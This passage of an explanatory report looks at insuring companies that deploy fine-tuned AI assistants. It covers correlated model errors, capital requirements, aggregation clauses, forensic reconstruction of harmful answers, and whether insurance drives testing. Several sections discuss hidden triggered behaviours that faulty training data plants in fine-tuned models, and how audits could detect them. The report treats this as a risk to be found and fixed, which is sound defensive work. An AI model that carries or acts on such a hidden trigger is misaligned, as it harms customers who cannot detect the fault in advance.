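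Using several suppliers may not prevent shared failures either, because different systems can make similar mistakes. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) summarises a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that calls this *correlation risk* and distinguishes it from *concentration risk*, which comes from depending on a common supplier. The study draws on interviews with 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives, and does not estimate how often such failures happen or what they cost.

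Some evidence suggests that correlation risk is large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because any two sensible forecasters will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

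Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate models' shared weaknesses from the difficulty of the questions. Across 27,842 test items, the typical agreement between models was 0.498 after allowing for chance. After Zinner also adjusted for each item's difficulty, the typical remaining correlation was about zero. But when Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became more than four times as common.

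Errors on the same questions matter less to an insurer than losses in the same year. If every lender's assistant struggles with questions about joint mortgages, and customers ask them at a steady rate, each lender will have a small, steady number of claims that the insurer can price. The danger is an event that makes many models fail at once, such as a new law that makes them all get a previously easy question wrong.

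### Whether fine-tuning makes failures more alike

Fine-tuning gives each company's model some new faults, but it doesn't reliably remove those inherited from the base model. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that models fine-tuned from the same base on different datasets still had related error rates, particularly when the datasets were similar. The relationship was weaker between models trained to sort news and models trained to detect emotions. Models that twenty lenders fine-tune on their own arrears letters are therefore likely to stay more alike than a lender's model and a hospital's.

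An older study, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), gives some reason for doubt. It tested whether shared components make the same people suffer bad outcomes from several systems, and unexpectedly found that sharing a base model did not always make this worse. The study used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are far simpler than the models companies fine-tune today.

Neither study measured rare, harmful answers. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) is about the models insurers use in their own calculations, but it proposes an experiment that could be adapted. Researchers would compare systems built on one shared model with systems built on separately trained ones, keeping everything else the same, and repeat the comparison after each company had fine-tuned its copy. Comparing the two results would show how much of the dependence between systems remained after fine-tuning.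 Until someone runs this experiment on customer assistants, an insurer should assume that fine-tuned copies share their base model's flaws.

Fine-tuning also makes a shared flaw harder to fix. When a provider corrects a hosted model, every customer using the corrected version benefits, but a lender with its own fine-tuned weights doesn't benefit until it retrains from the corrected base and tests again. A backup model from another provider helps during an outage, but the lender has no reason to switch to it if nobody has noticed the bad advice.

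### Why linked risks need more capital

An insurer holds capital to pay losses that exceed what it expected. Suppose it covers 100 lenders, each with a 1% chance of a $5 million loss during the year. The expected total is $5 million, whether or not the lenders' risks are connected.

If the risks are independent, the number of losses k follows the binomial formula:

P(k losses) = C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

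Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k lenders from 100. The chance of more than four losses is about 0.3%, so $20 million covers the losses in at least 199 years out of 200, the standard in EU insurance rules. If one defect decides all 100 outcomes, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing $500 million.

The middle row of the table assumes that a tenth of each lender's risk comes from a shared defect, which has a 0.1% chance of hitting all 100 lenders in a year.

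| Portfolio | Expected loss | Chance of a year with no loss | Enough in 199 years out of 200 | Average loss in the worst 0.5% of years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | $5 million | 37% | $20 million | $24 million |
| One-tenth shared | $5 million | 40% | $20 million | $119 million |
| Fully linked | $5 million | 99% | $500 million | $500 million |

Investors expect a return on the capital they provide. If they want 10% a year on everything above the expected loss, the charge is $15,000 per lender for the independent portfolio and $495,000 for the fully linked one. Hardly any lender would pay the second charge, which is about ten times the expected loss of $50,000 per lender, so insurers prefer to exclude failures of the base model or keep limits low. A $1 million limit on each policy would cut the largest possible loss from $500 million to $100 million.

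The middle row is the most worrying for a regulator. On the 199-in-200 standard, the portfolio looks exactly as safe as the independent one, although one rare defect could ruin the insurer. Averaging the losses in the worst years reveals the problem, but only if somebody has estimated how much of the risk is shared.

That estimate has to start with a list of each policyholder's base model and version, data suppliers and fine-tuning contractor. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how much of the market depends on the same providers and data sources. With such a list, an insurer can estimate what it would pay in a specific scenario, such as one where the consultancy's practice conversations proved faulty, 30 policyholders had used them, and half of those models gave the bad advice. The figure would be rough, but it could still lead the insurer to decline a thirty-first applicant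 that had used the same conversations.

### When many losses count as one

An *aggregation clause* decides when a policy treats related losses as a single loss. This determines how many deductibles the policyholder pays and how many limits apply. For 40 borrowers who each lose $60,000, the insurer's payment could be any of these, assuming that no annual limit comes into play:

| Terms for each loss | 40 separate losses | One combined loss |
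| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 deductible, $1 million limit | $2 million | $1 million |
| $50,000 deductible, $3 million limit | $400,000 | $2.35 million |

The lender wants the losses to be separate under the first terms and combined under the second. Neither side can know which reading will suit it until the losses occur, so the best time to agree the wording is before the policy starts.

Clauses often combine losses that come from one "event" or "cause", or from "related" acts. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts have looked at how close together losses were in time and place, but these tests work poorly for software. The 40 borrowers may live in different towns and have received their answers over six months, even though one folder of bad letters caused all of those answers.

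Trout and colleagues suggest that the policy could name the factor that connects losses, for instance by saying whether losses from similar false answers caused by one bad dataset count together. Using "the same model" as that factor would be too broad, because it would combine the borrower's lost van with an unrelated libel. A narrower clause could combine losses only when the assistant gave substantially the same harmful advice because of the same fault in its data, settings or instructions.

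The clause should also assign the combined loss to a policy year. Many claims-made policies place all related claims in the year of the first one. If one borrower claims in June, the policy renews in July and 39 more borrowers claim in September, all 40 claims would then fall under the earlier policy and share whatever remains of its limit.

The insurer faces the same question in its own reinsurance. Suppose its reinsurer pays losses above $20 million from any one event, and a base-model defect costs the insurer $500,000 at each of 100 lenders. The reinsurer owes $30 million if the defect counts as one event, but nothing if each lender's training run counts as a separate event.

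### Reconstructing a harmful answer

The insurer's *claims adjuster*, who investigates losses, needs evidence to determine whether 40 losses share a cause. A lender that has just learned what its assistant told a borrower will want to retrain or delete the model immediately, which could destroy that evidence. It should take the assistant offline to stop the harm, copy everything, and only then repair it.

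The records preserved for a claim should include the model's weights or adapter, the filters, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the full conversation and the settings that control randomness. These records can prove that the lender's assistant gave the disputed answer, which version gave it and who else received something similar, but they cannot show why it gave that answer. Without the logs, the adjuster may have only a borrower's screenshot and the lender's account of events, and nobody can repeat the failure without the weights.

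A customer of a closed model should ask the provider in writing to keep the weights. A company may delete conversation logs after 30 days to protect privacy, but a hidden fault may take six months to surface. Storing logs for longer in a restricted archive would serve both privacy and the investigation of faults better than keeping everything in the ordinary system.

Trout and colleagues recommend rerunning the prompt on the base model, without the deployer's additions. The adjuster should ask both models the same question many times. If the fine-tuned model gives the harmful answer in 35 of 100 runs and the base model gives it in none of 100, the fine-tuning probably contributed. The base model's true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

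Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* warns that it can be hard to show whether a system would have given a different answer under slightly different conditions. Running the system repeatedly can partly settle this, but if the provider has withdrawn the base model, the adjuster must rely on any comparison the lender made before launch.

**Inspecting the training data** could give the adjuster a likely source, such as 300 old letters that tell borrowers to skip payments. A stronger test is to retrain the model without those letters, using several random seeds, and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is affordable for a small adapter but not for a project like Thomson Reuters's. A dataset that looks harmless doesn't clear its supplier, because it may still have caused the behaviour through subliminal learning. If the lender has no record of where each batch came from, it may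 be unable to recover the money from a supplier even when it knows that its data caused the loss.

An adjuster may sensibly check the assistant's instructions and retrieved documents before searching the training data, because this is often the cheapest check. The assistant may have accurately repeated an expired payment-holiday policy from the lender's files. In that case the training may not have caused the error, and the adjuster can confirm this by removing the document and asking again. Instructions can also cause bad answers, for example by telling the model never to discourage a customer. The check may be impossible if the lender has overwritten the old instructions, or if the assistant relied on an outside web page that has since changed.

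Testing the parts separately and together can reveal a cause that doesn't appear when either part is tested alone. These invented results give the number of harmful answers in 100 attempts.

| | Plain question | Question in the full live system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2 | 35 |

An adjuster who reran only the plain question would see 0 against 2 and might dismiss the answer as an ordinary error. The full table suggests that training created the behaviour and that something in the live system triggers it. Swapping the template, instructions and documents one at a time would show which of them is the trigger.

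A complete reconstruction could cost more than a single $60,000 claim, and Trout and colleagues expect few claims to justify one. But one reconstruction can serve all 40 borrowers' claims, and if the fault lies in the consultancy's conversations, the insurer can warn the other 29 lenders that bought them. Trout and colleagues also doubt that examining the model's internals will be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are and providers restrict access to their models.

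## Whether insurance makes companies test more rigorously

Insurance might make fine-tuned models safer by giving companies a reason to test them more, if insurers charge careful companies less and turn careless ones away. But it also creates moral hazard, because a company that no longer pays for its model's mistakes has less reason to look for them. Insurance increases testing overall only if the first effect is larger.

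Legal scholars call the hopeful view "regulation by insurance". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the dispute. Trout works for AIUC and is also first author on the market plan, though AIUC did not fund the 2025 article.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurance can reduce harm. As Trout summarises it, insurers do much of a regulator's work when they estimate harm, decide which precautions are worthwhile, inspect customers and investigate claims. They also have a financial motive to prevent losses after selling a policy, because they keep the money they would have paid out. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz responded in 2022 with cases where insurers failed to control moral hazard, charged too little in order to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability by complying superficially and hiding information. Both sides accept that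 insurance sometimes reduces harm but disagree about how often.

Insurance will make a lender test its assistant more rigorously only if the lender faces enough liability to want cover and the insurer can recognise a well-tested model. The tests must also cost less than they save on the premium, and no rival insurer can be offering similar cover without requiring them.

### Whether liability makes companies want cover

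*Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, responds to a California working group's draft report on advanced AI. The commenters object to the report's suggestion that insurance without liability will make AI companies bear the costs they cause. They warn that insurance "likely will not work without liability", because a company that doesn't have to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it.

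Deployers meet this condition better than model providers do, because providers' contracts leave deployers with most of the loss. Customers can also create demand for insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they have the right insurance.

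A company cannot lose more than it owns. A lender with $2 million in assets has little reason to care whether a hidden fault would cost $2 million or $5 million. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. Trout reports strong evidence from environmental law that judgment-proof companies take too little care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

Insurers can also reduce liability without reducing harm. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff which found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information. A lawyer might advise a lender not to audit its model, because a bad result could later be used to prove carelessness. Trout argues that this tactic is less useful under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was. But a borrower suing for negligence still has to prove carelessness, so the lender still has a reason to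 avoid an audit.

Trout's own theory implies that insurance would do little about a lender's ordinary failures. He expects insurance to add least where accidents are small and frequent and hurt a company's own customers, because the company already loses business over them. One of his examples is a consumer who suffers minor harm after taking faulty advice from an AI model. He expects much more from insurance against rare disasters that cost over $100 million and harm third parties.

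A latent behaviour fits neither description, because it hurts customers who cannot detect it in advance and so cannot take their business elsewhere. Trout finds that liability adds more when buyers cannot judge a product's safety, and that insurers can help by certifying it. His theory therefore gives some support to insuring against hidden faults, though less than it gives to insuring a nuclear plant.

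### Whether insurers can recognise a well-tested model

Most insurers cannot do this yet. CSIS calls the gap between what insurers and their customers know the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. It quotes a mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, whose answers were based on "views and opinions rather than data in most cases".

Nuclear insurance shows that insurers can judge a risk with very few claims if they inspect it closely. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US power plants, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium after inspections. Trout cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor. The later record fitted that figure better than the once in 20,000 years estimated in a government report of the time.

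That kind of attention is expensive, and the US has only about a hundred commercial reactors. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. The largest specialist AI policies stop at $50 million. An insurer that earns $77,600 from a lender cannot afford to have an engineer work on that account all year. Insurers may also have a legal reason to avoid safety work, because courts can hold them liable for the work they take on.

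Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will be able to price one AI company's risk differently from another's. They expect premiums to depend on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. Trout replies that even crude prices discourage companies from using risky systems too widely. That may be true, but a premium based on size gives the lender a reason to use its assistant less, not to test it more rigorously.

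Trout's better reply is that an insurer can require a precaution without knowing exactly how much it is worth, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second code when they log in. However, while an underwriter can easily check whether a login asks for a second code, it is much harder to check whether an audit was good enough to find a hidden trigger.

### Whether the discount pays for the tests

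In the worked premium, the lender had a 2% chance of losing $5 million because of a hidden behaviour, and an audit followed by complete repairs was worth up to $70,000 a year. Suppose the audit costs $60,000, an invented figure. The premium without an audit is about $179,500. The table uses the largest discounts that Trout and colleagues report from cyber insurance (25%) and the widest premium difference they report from nuclear insurance (about 40%).

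| The lender's position | What the audit saves the lender | Worth $60,000? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninsured, able to pay the whole loss | $70,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $2 million to lose | $28,000 | No |
| Fully insured, no discount | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured, 25% discount | $44,900 | No |
| Fully insured, 40% discount | $71,800 | Yes |

Insurance can increase or reduce testing. A wealthy lender would pay for the audit if it were uninsured, but would stop if it bought full cover with a discount of the size cyber insurers give. A poorer lender would skip the audit if it were uninsured, but a 40% discount would lead it to buy one. Insurance increases testing most at companies that could not have paid for the damage themselves.

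Deductibles and fear of bad publicity give an insured lender some reason to test even without a premium discount. Retraining weakens the incentive that a discount adds. If the lender trains three new versions in a year and each needs a full audit, the audits cost $180,000, which is more than the entire premium. Later audits would have to be much cheaper for a discount to encourage testing.

With the example's numbers, a clean audit would justify a discount of about 57%, so an insurer that trusted the audit could afford to offer a larger discount than either precedent. An AI exclusion puts the lender back in one of the uninsured rows. That is bad for customers if the lender cannot pay them, but it gives a solvent lender more reason to test.

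### Whether competition erodes the requirements

Suppose one insurer requires the $60,000 audit and charges a $77,600 premium, while a rival asks only for a short form and charges $120,000. The lender would pay $137,600 in total with the first insurer, so it chooses the second. The rival is charging too little for the risk, but it may not find out for years.

Trout expects some insurers to behave like this in a new market, because low prices win customers and bring in claims data. He also describes a problem raised by Abraham and Schwarcz. If an insurer pays to make its customer safer, a competitor can take the benefit by offering that customer a lower price.

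Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and market bodies to insist on minimum requirements. They think that under such pressure, insurers might have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier and reduced the surge in ransomware claims in 2020 and 2021. Reinsurers could be well placed to apply this pressure in AI insurance if the market develops like cyber insurance, where they receive about half of all premiums.

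Reducing competition among insurers would also help, up to a point. According to Trout, monopoly insurers and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, tend to invest more in preventing losses. But where liability depends on negligence, a monopoly insurer may not want better tests to exist. A new audit that reliably found hidden triggers would make every policyholder that had skipped it look negligent, and the insurer could have to pay claims for all of them.

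### What earlier kinds of insurance achieved

Insured companies often have fewer losses than uninsured ones, but this does not prove that insurance made them careful. Careful companies may be more eager to buy insurance, and insurers may accept only careful companies.

Cyber insurance illustrates the difficulty. Trout and colleagues compare insurers' *loss ratios*, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. The best quarter of cyber insurers have had ratios well below the market's, and the gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 to 74 percentage points when ransomware surged in 2020. They conclude that insurers' security requirements and advice must be having an effect. But they sorted the insurers by loss ratio, so luck alone would produce some of the gap, and choosing safer customers would produce more. They also cite a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses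 rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, though self-selection could explain that difference too.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, extend their scepticism about cyber insurance to AI. According to CSIS's summary, they found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements, enforced them unevenly, and paid ransoms that arguably financed further attacks. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts can be right, since insurers seem to have spread one simple, visible precaution without making companies much better at finding unfamiliar weaknesses.

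A study of American drivers separates selection from the effect of monitoring more convincingly. Trout reports that safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount, and that they then became 30% safer. This suggests that monitoring can change behaviour when money depends on the results. However, the insurer measured the driving itself, whereas a lender's tests cover only a sample of what its assistant does.

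Research on pollution insurance fits Trout's theory. Insurance for small, frequent pollution at best helped a little and sometimes made companies less careful, but insurance for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

Supporters of AI insurance often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which American property insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Its mark became an informal requirement for insurance, shops began to insist on it, and wiring codes later required certified products. Trout and colleagues cite a circuit breaker that detects dangerous electrical arcs. The laboratory issued a standard for it in 1996, and the US electrical code required it from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 a year in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The standard probably helped, but by then the code was making builders comply,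 and houses and appliances also changed in many other ways. A lender can also retrain an assistant the week after it is certified, whereas a circuit breaker stays the same after it leaves the factory.

Anaesthesia is a closer match, because the insurers mainly contributed information. American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential records of malpractice claims, worked out what had gone wrong, and published safer practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, patient deaths fell tenfold, to about 1 in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Trout and colleagues say that many experts regard the project as a major cause. Medicine was also improving in other ways, so it is uncertain how much the insurers contributed. No comparable pool of claims exists for fine-tuned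 models.

Nuclear power has the largest rewards and the most intensive inspections, but the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 happened at a plant whose operator already had liability insurance. Afterwards, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another and a mutual insurer that covered only the institute's members. Serious incidents then declined sharply. Trout accepts that it is hard to know what would have happened without insurance, and stresses that federal regulators could still take away a plant's licence. The operators also knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, whereas lenders have much less reason to police one another's chatbots.

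### What AI insurers reward so far

CSIS reports that AIUC requires AIUC-1 certification for cover, and that the voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026. ElevenLabs and Lovable, the certified coding platform, both sell AI products to other businesses, so they have a commercial reason to show customers a certificate. Neither case shows how much testing the company would have done anyway.

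Other insurers have begun to look at their customers' systems. CSIS says that Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover, and that Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring it. Munich Re's approach is closer to what insuring a fine-tuned model requires, because a company can answer questions about governance without testing anything.

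No insurer appears to have published a discount schedule for AI test results, or a count of applicants it rejected because a model failed. Trout and colleagues recommend such discounts, but their examples come from nuclear and cyber insurance. Insurers may be rewarding good test results privately. If so, a lender deciding whether to spend $60,000 on an audit cannot know what it will get in return.

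An insurer could find out whether discounts encourage audits by offering a discount to a randomly chosen half of its applicants and counting how many in each half commission an audit. It should also count the faults that those audits find and the companies then repair, because more testing isn't useful if the tests are weak.

### When one company sets the standard and sells the cover

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, helps companies meet it, tests their systems, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for companies that pass. A company that fails brings AIUC less business than one that passes, so AIUC has a reason to be lenient. It also has a reason to write a standard that favours its own services.

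Trout and colleagues reply that insurers in general should be stricter than ordinary assurance firms, because an insurer has to pay if the certified system fails, while an assurance firm collects its fee either way. AIUC's use of accredited outside auditors is a further safeguard. The fire insurers who founded Underwriters Laboratories also had a financial interest in its standards.

The reply is convincing only to the extent that AIUC shares in the losses. Insurers at Lloyd's back the cover that comes with Lovable's certificate, so other companies' money is at risk. Those insurers should ask how much AIUC itself would lose if a certified agent failed badly, and they should occasionally have its tests repeated by someone else. Outsiders cannot judge how strict AIUC is until it publishes pass rates and compares insurance claims from certified companies with those from other companies.

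### Whether a certificate rewards the search for hidden faults

In an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, an AIUC employee asks whether outside verification will "devolve into box-ticking exercises". This risk is greater for latent behaviour than for familiar failures. AIUC-1's quarterly tests cover harmful answers and invented facts, but the standard never mentions fine-tuning. A lender with $60,000 to spend on testing will naturally spend it on the tests that earn the certificate. It might then do more testing overall but less to find hidden triggers.

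Claims will not quickly lead companies that skip the audit to start testing. Trout explains that insurers struggle with harm that emerges years after its cause, because they cannot adjust the customer's premium in time. A hidden behaviour may surface sooner than that, but it can easily stay hidden until after a policy ends, and most companies that skip the audit will never have a claim. Insurers would therefore have to reward companies for searching for hidden behaviour.

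If an insurer gives a discount only for a clean audit, the lender will prefer an auditor who finds nothing. It would be better for the insurer to reward a thorough audit and the repair of any faults found, and to accept only auditors who can detect a fault that the insurer has planted in a test model.

History is somewhat encouraging. Trout finds that insurers handle known dangers fairly well, even when they can't estimate them precisely, but fail badly with dangers that nobody has considered. Life insurers, who had models of epidemics, coped with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers took heavy losses. Before 2000, insurers who had heard about the computer date bug excluded it from coverage and pressed customers to fix their systems. Research on emergent misalignment has now made hidden faults a known danger, though insurers still have to ask about them.

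### The CSIS proposals

CSIS wants the US government to build the information and institutions that cyber insurers never had. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the concern behind this is exaggerated, because ordinary policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber. CSIS answers that its proposals would bring that market years sooner. For testing, the quality of the market matters as much as how soon it arrives, since cyber insurers built a large market without strictly regulating the companies they covered.

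**Incident reporting.** The standards agency NIST would run a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one pilots use to report near misses, and a law would require reports of severe incidents in areas such as healthcare. Even Schwarcz and Wolff support compulsory reporting. This is the most useful of the proposals for fine-tuned models, provided each report names the base model and describes the training data. The database should also accept reports of faults that companies found in testing, which could begin to show how many fine-tuned models have a triggered behaviour. That is one of the numbers insurers lack for calculating premiums.

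CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to share than security flaws because they don't help attackers in the same way. That is true when a model invents a medical code, but not when the report reveals a trigger for hidden misbehaviour. If thirty lenders bought the same bad training data, publishing the trigger would tell anyone how to set off the fault in all their assistants. The database would need to withhold the trigger until the lenders had fixed their models.

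**Coordination between regulators.** State insurance commissioners would agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, identify gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. This would help buyers but affect testing only indirectly. The commissioners could encourage testing more by favouring exclusions that restore cover for a model that has passed agreed tests, because under a blanket exclusion a lender gets no cover however well its model performs in tests.

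Governments would license independent verifiers, expert bodies that check AI systems, and a successful check would carry weight in court. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS paper. Connecticut has passed a law for a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers, starting in July 2027. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified company is not liable for harm of the kind the verifier checked, unless the claimant has clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, deception or concealment.

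Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks shopped for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a licence, that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check, and that insurers relying on them would still have their own money at risk. The ban on owning shares does not address the fee, which is central to Weil's objection. Letting the insurer choose the verifier would address it better.

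Ohio's approach also threatens the incentive to test rigorously. If a verified assistant ruins 40 borrowers through a trigger that the verifier missed, the presumption could defeat their claims. The lender and its insurer would then have little financial reason to search for rare faults beyond what the verifier requires. Connecticut's version is less risky because it makes verification one piece of evidence in court. The state's university also has to evaluate the pilot before the legislature decides whether to keep it.

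Under a federal backstop, the government would pay for AI catastrophes too large for private insurers, but only after companies had covered a first layer of losses and the industry had funded a second. CSIS takes this design from nuclear insurance. The backstop would not affect a single lender's faulty assistant, though it might matter if a base model failed everywhere at once.

CSIS says that a backstop that never triggers would cost nothing. It could still change behaviour, because companies that expect a rescue have less reason to prevent a disaster. The nuclear design only partly prevents this. Trout notes that from 1975 US nuclear operators had to share the cost after a major accident, yet they did not build an effective system for policing one another until after the Three Mile Island accident, when they were paying premiums in advance.

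### Compulsory insurance

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. The requirement would apply even to companies that could not pay large damages, which have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. It would also stop companies from avoiding an insurer's tests by going uninsured.

Trout warns that the details of the law could defeat its purpose. If it covered many developers and deployers, required only modest coverage limits and allowed wide exclusions, insurers would compete for thousands of small policies and make little effort on each. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own and which do little to challenge them. The lender would probably have more paperwork to complete but no reason to test more rigorously.

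He prefers a narrow requirement for the few developers of the most advanced models. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, could not use their own captive insurers, and would ideally form a mutual. This could lead to serious testing of base models, but it would not oblige anyone to examine what a lender's assistant had learned from the lender's old letters.

Requiring deployers to buy insurance would make most sense where a hidden fault could injure people and the company could not pay for the harm, as with a small clinic whose AI assistant recommends doses. The law would have to specify the minimum tests and bar insurers from excluding fine-tuned models that passed them. Otherwise, the clinic could satisfy the law with the cheapest policy, from an insurer that had never tested the clinic's model.
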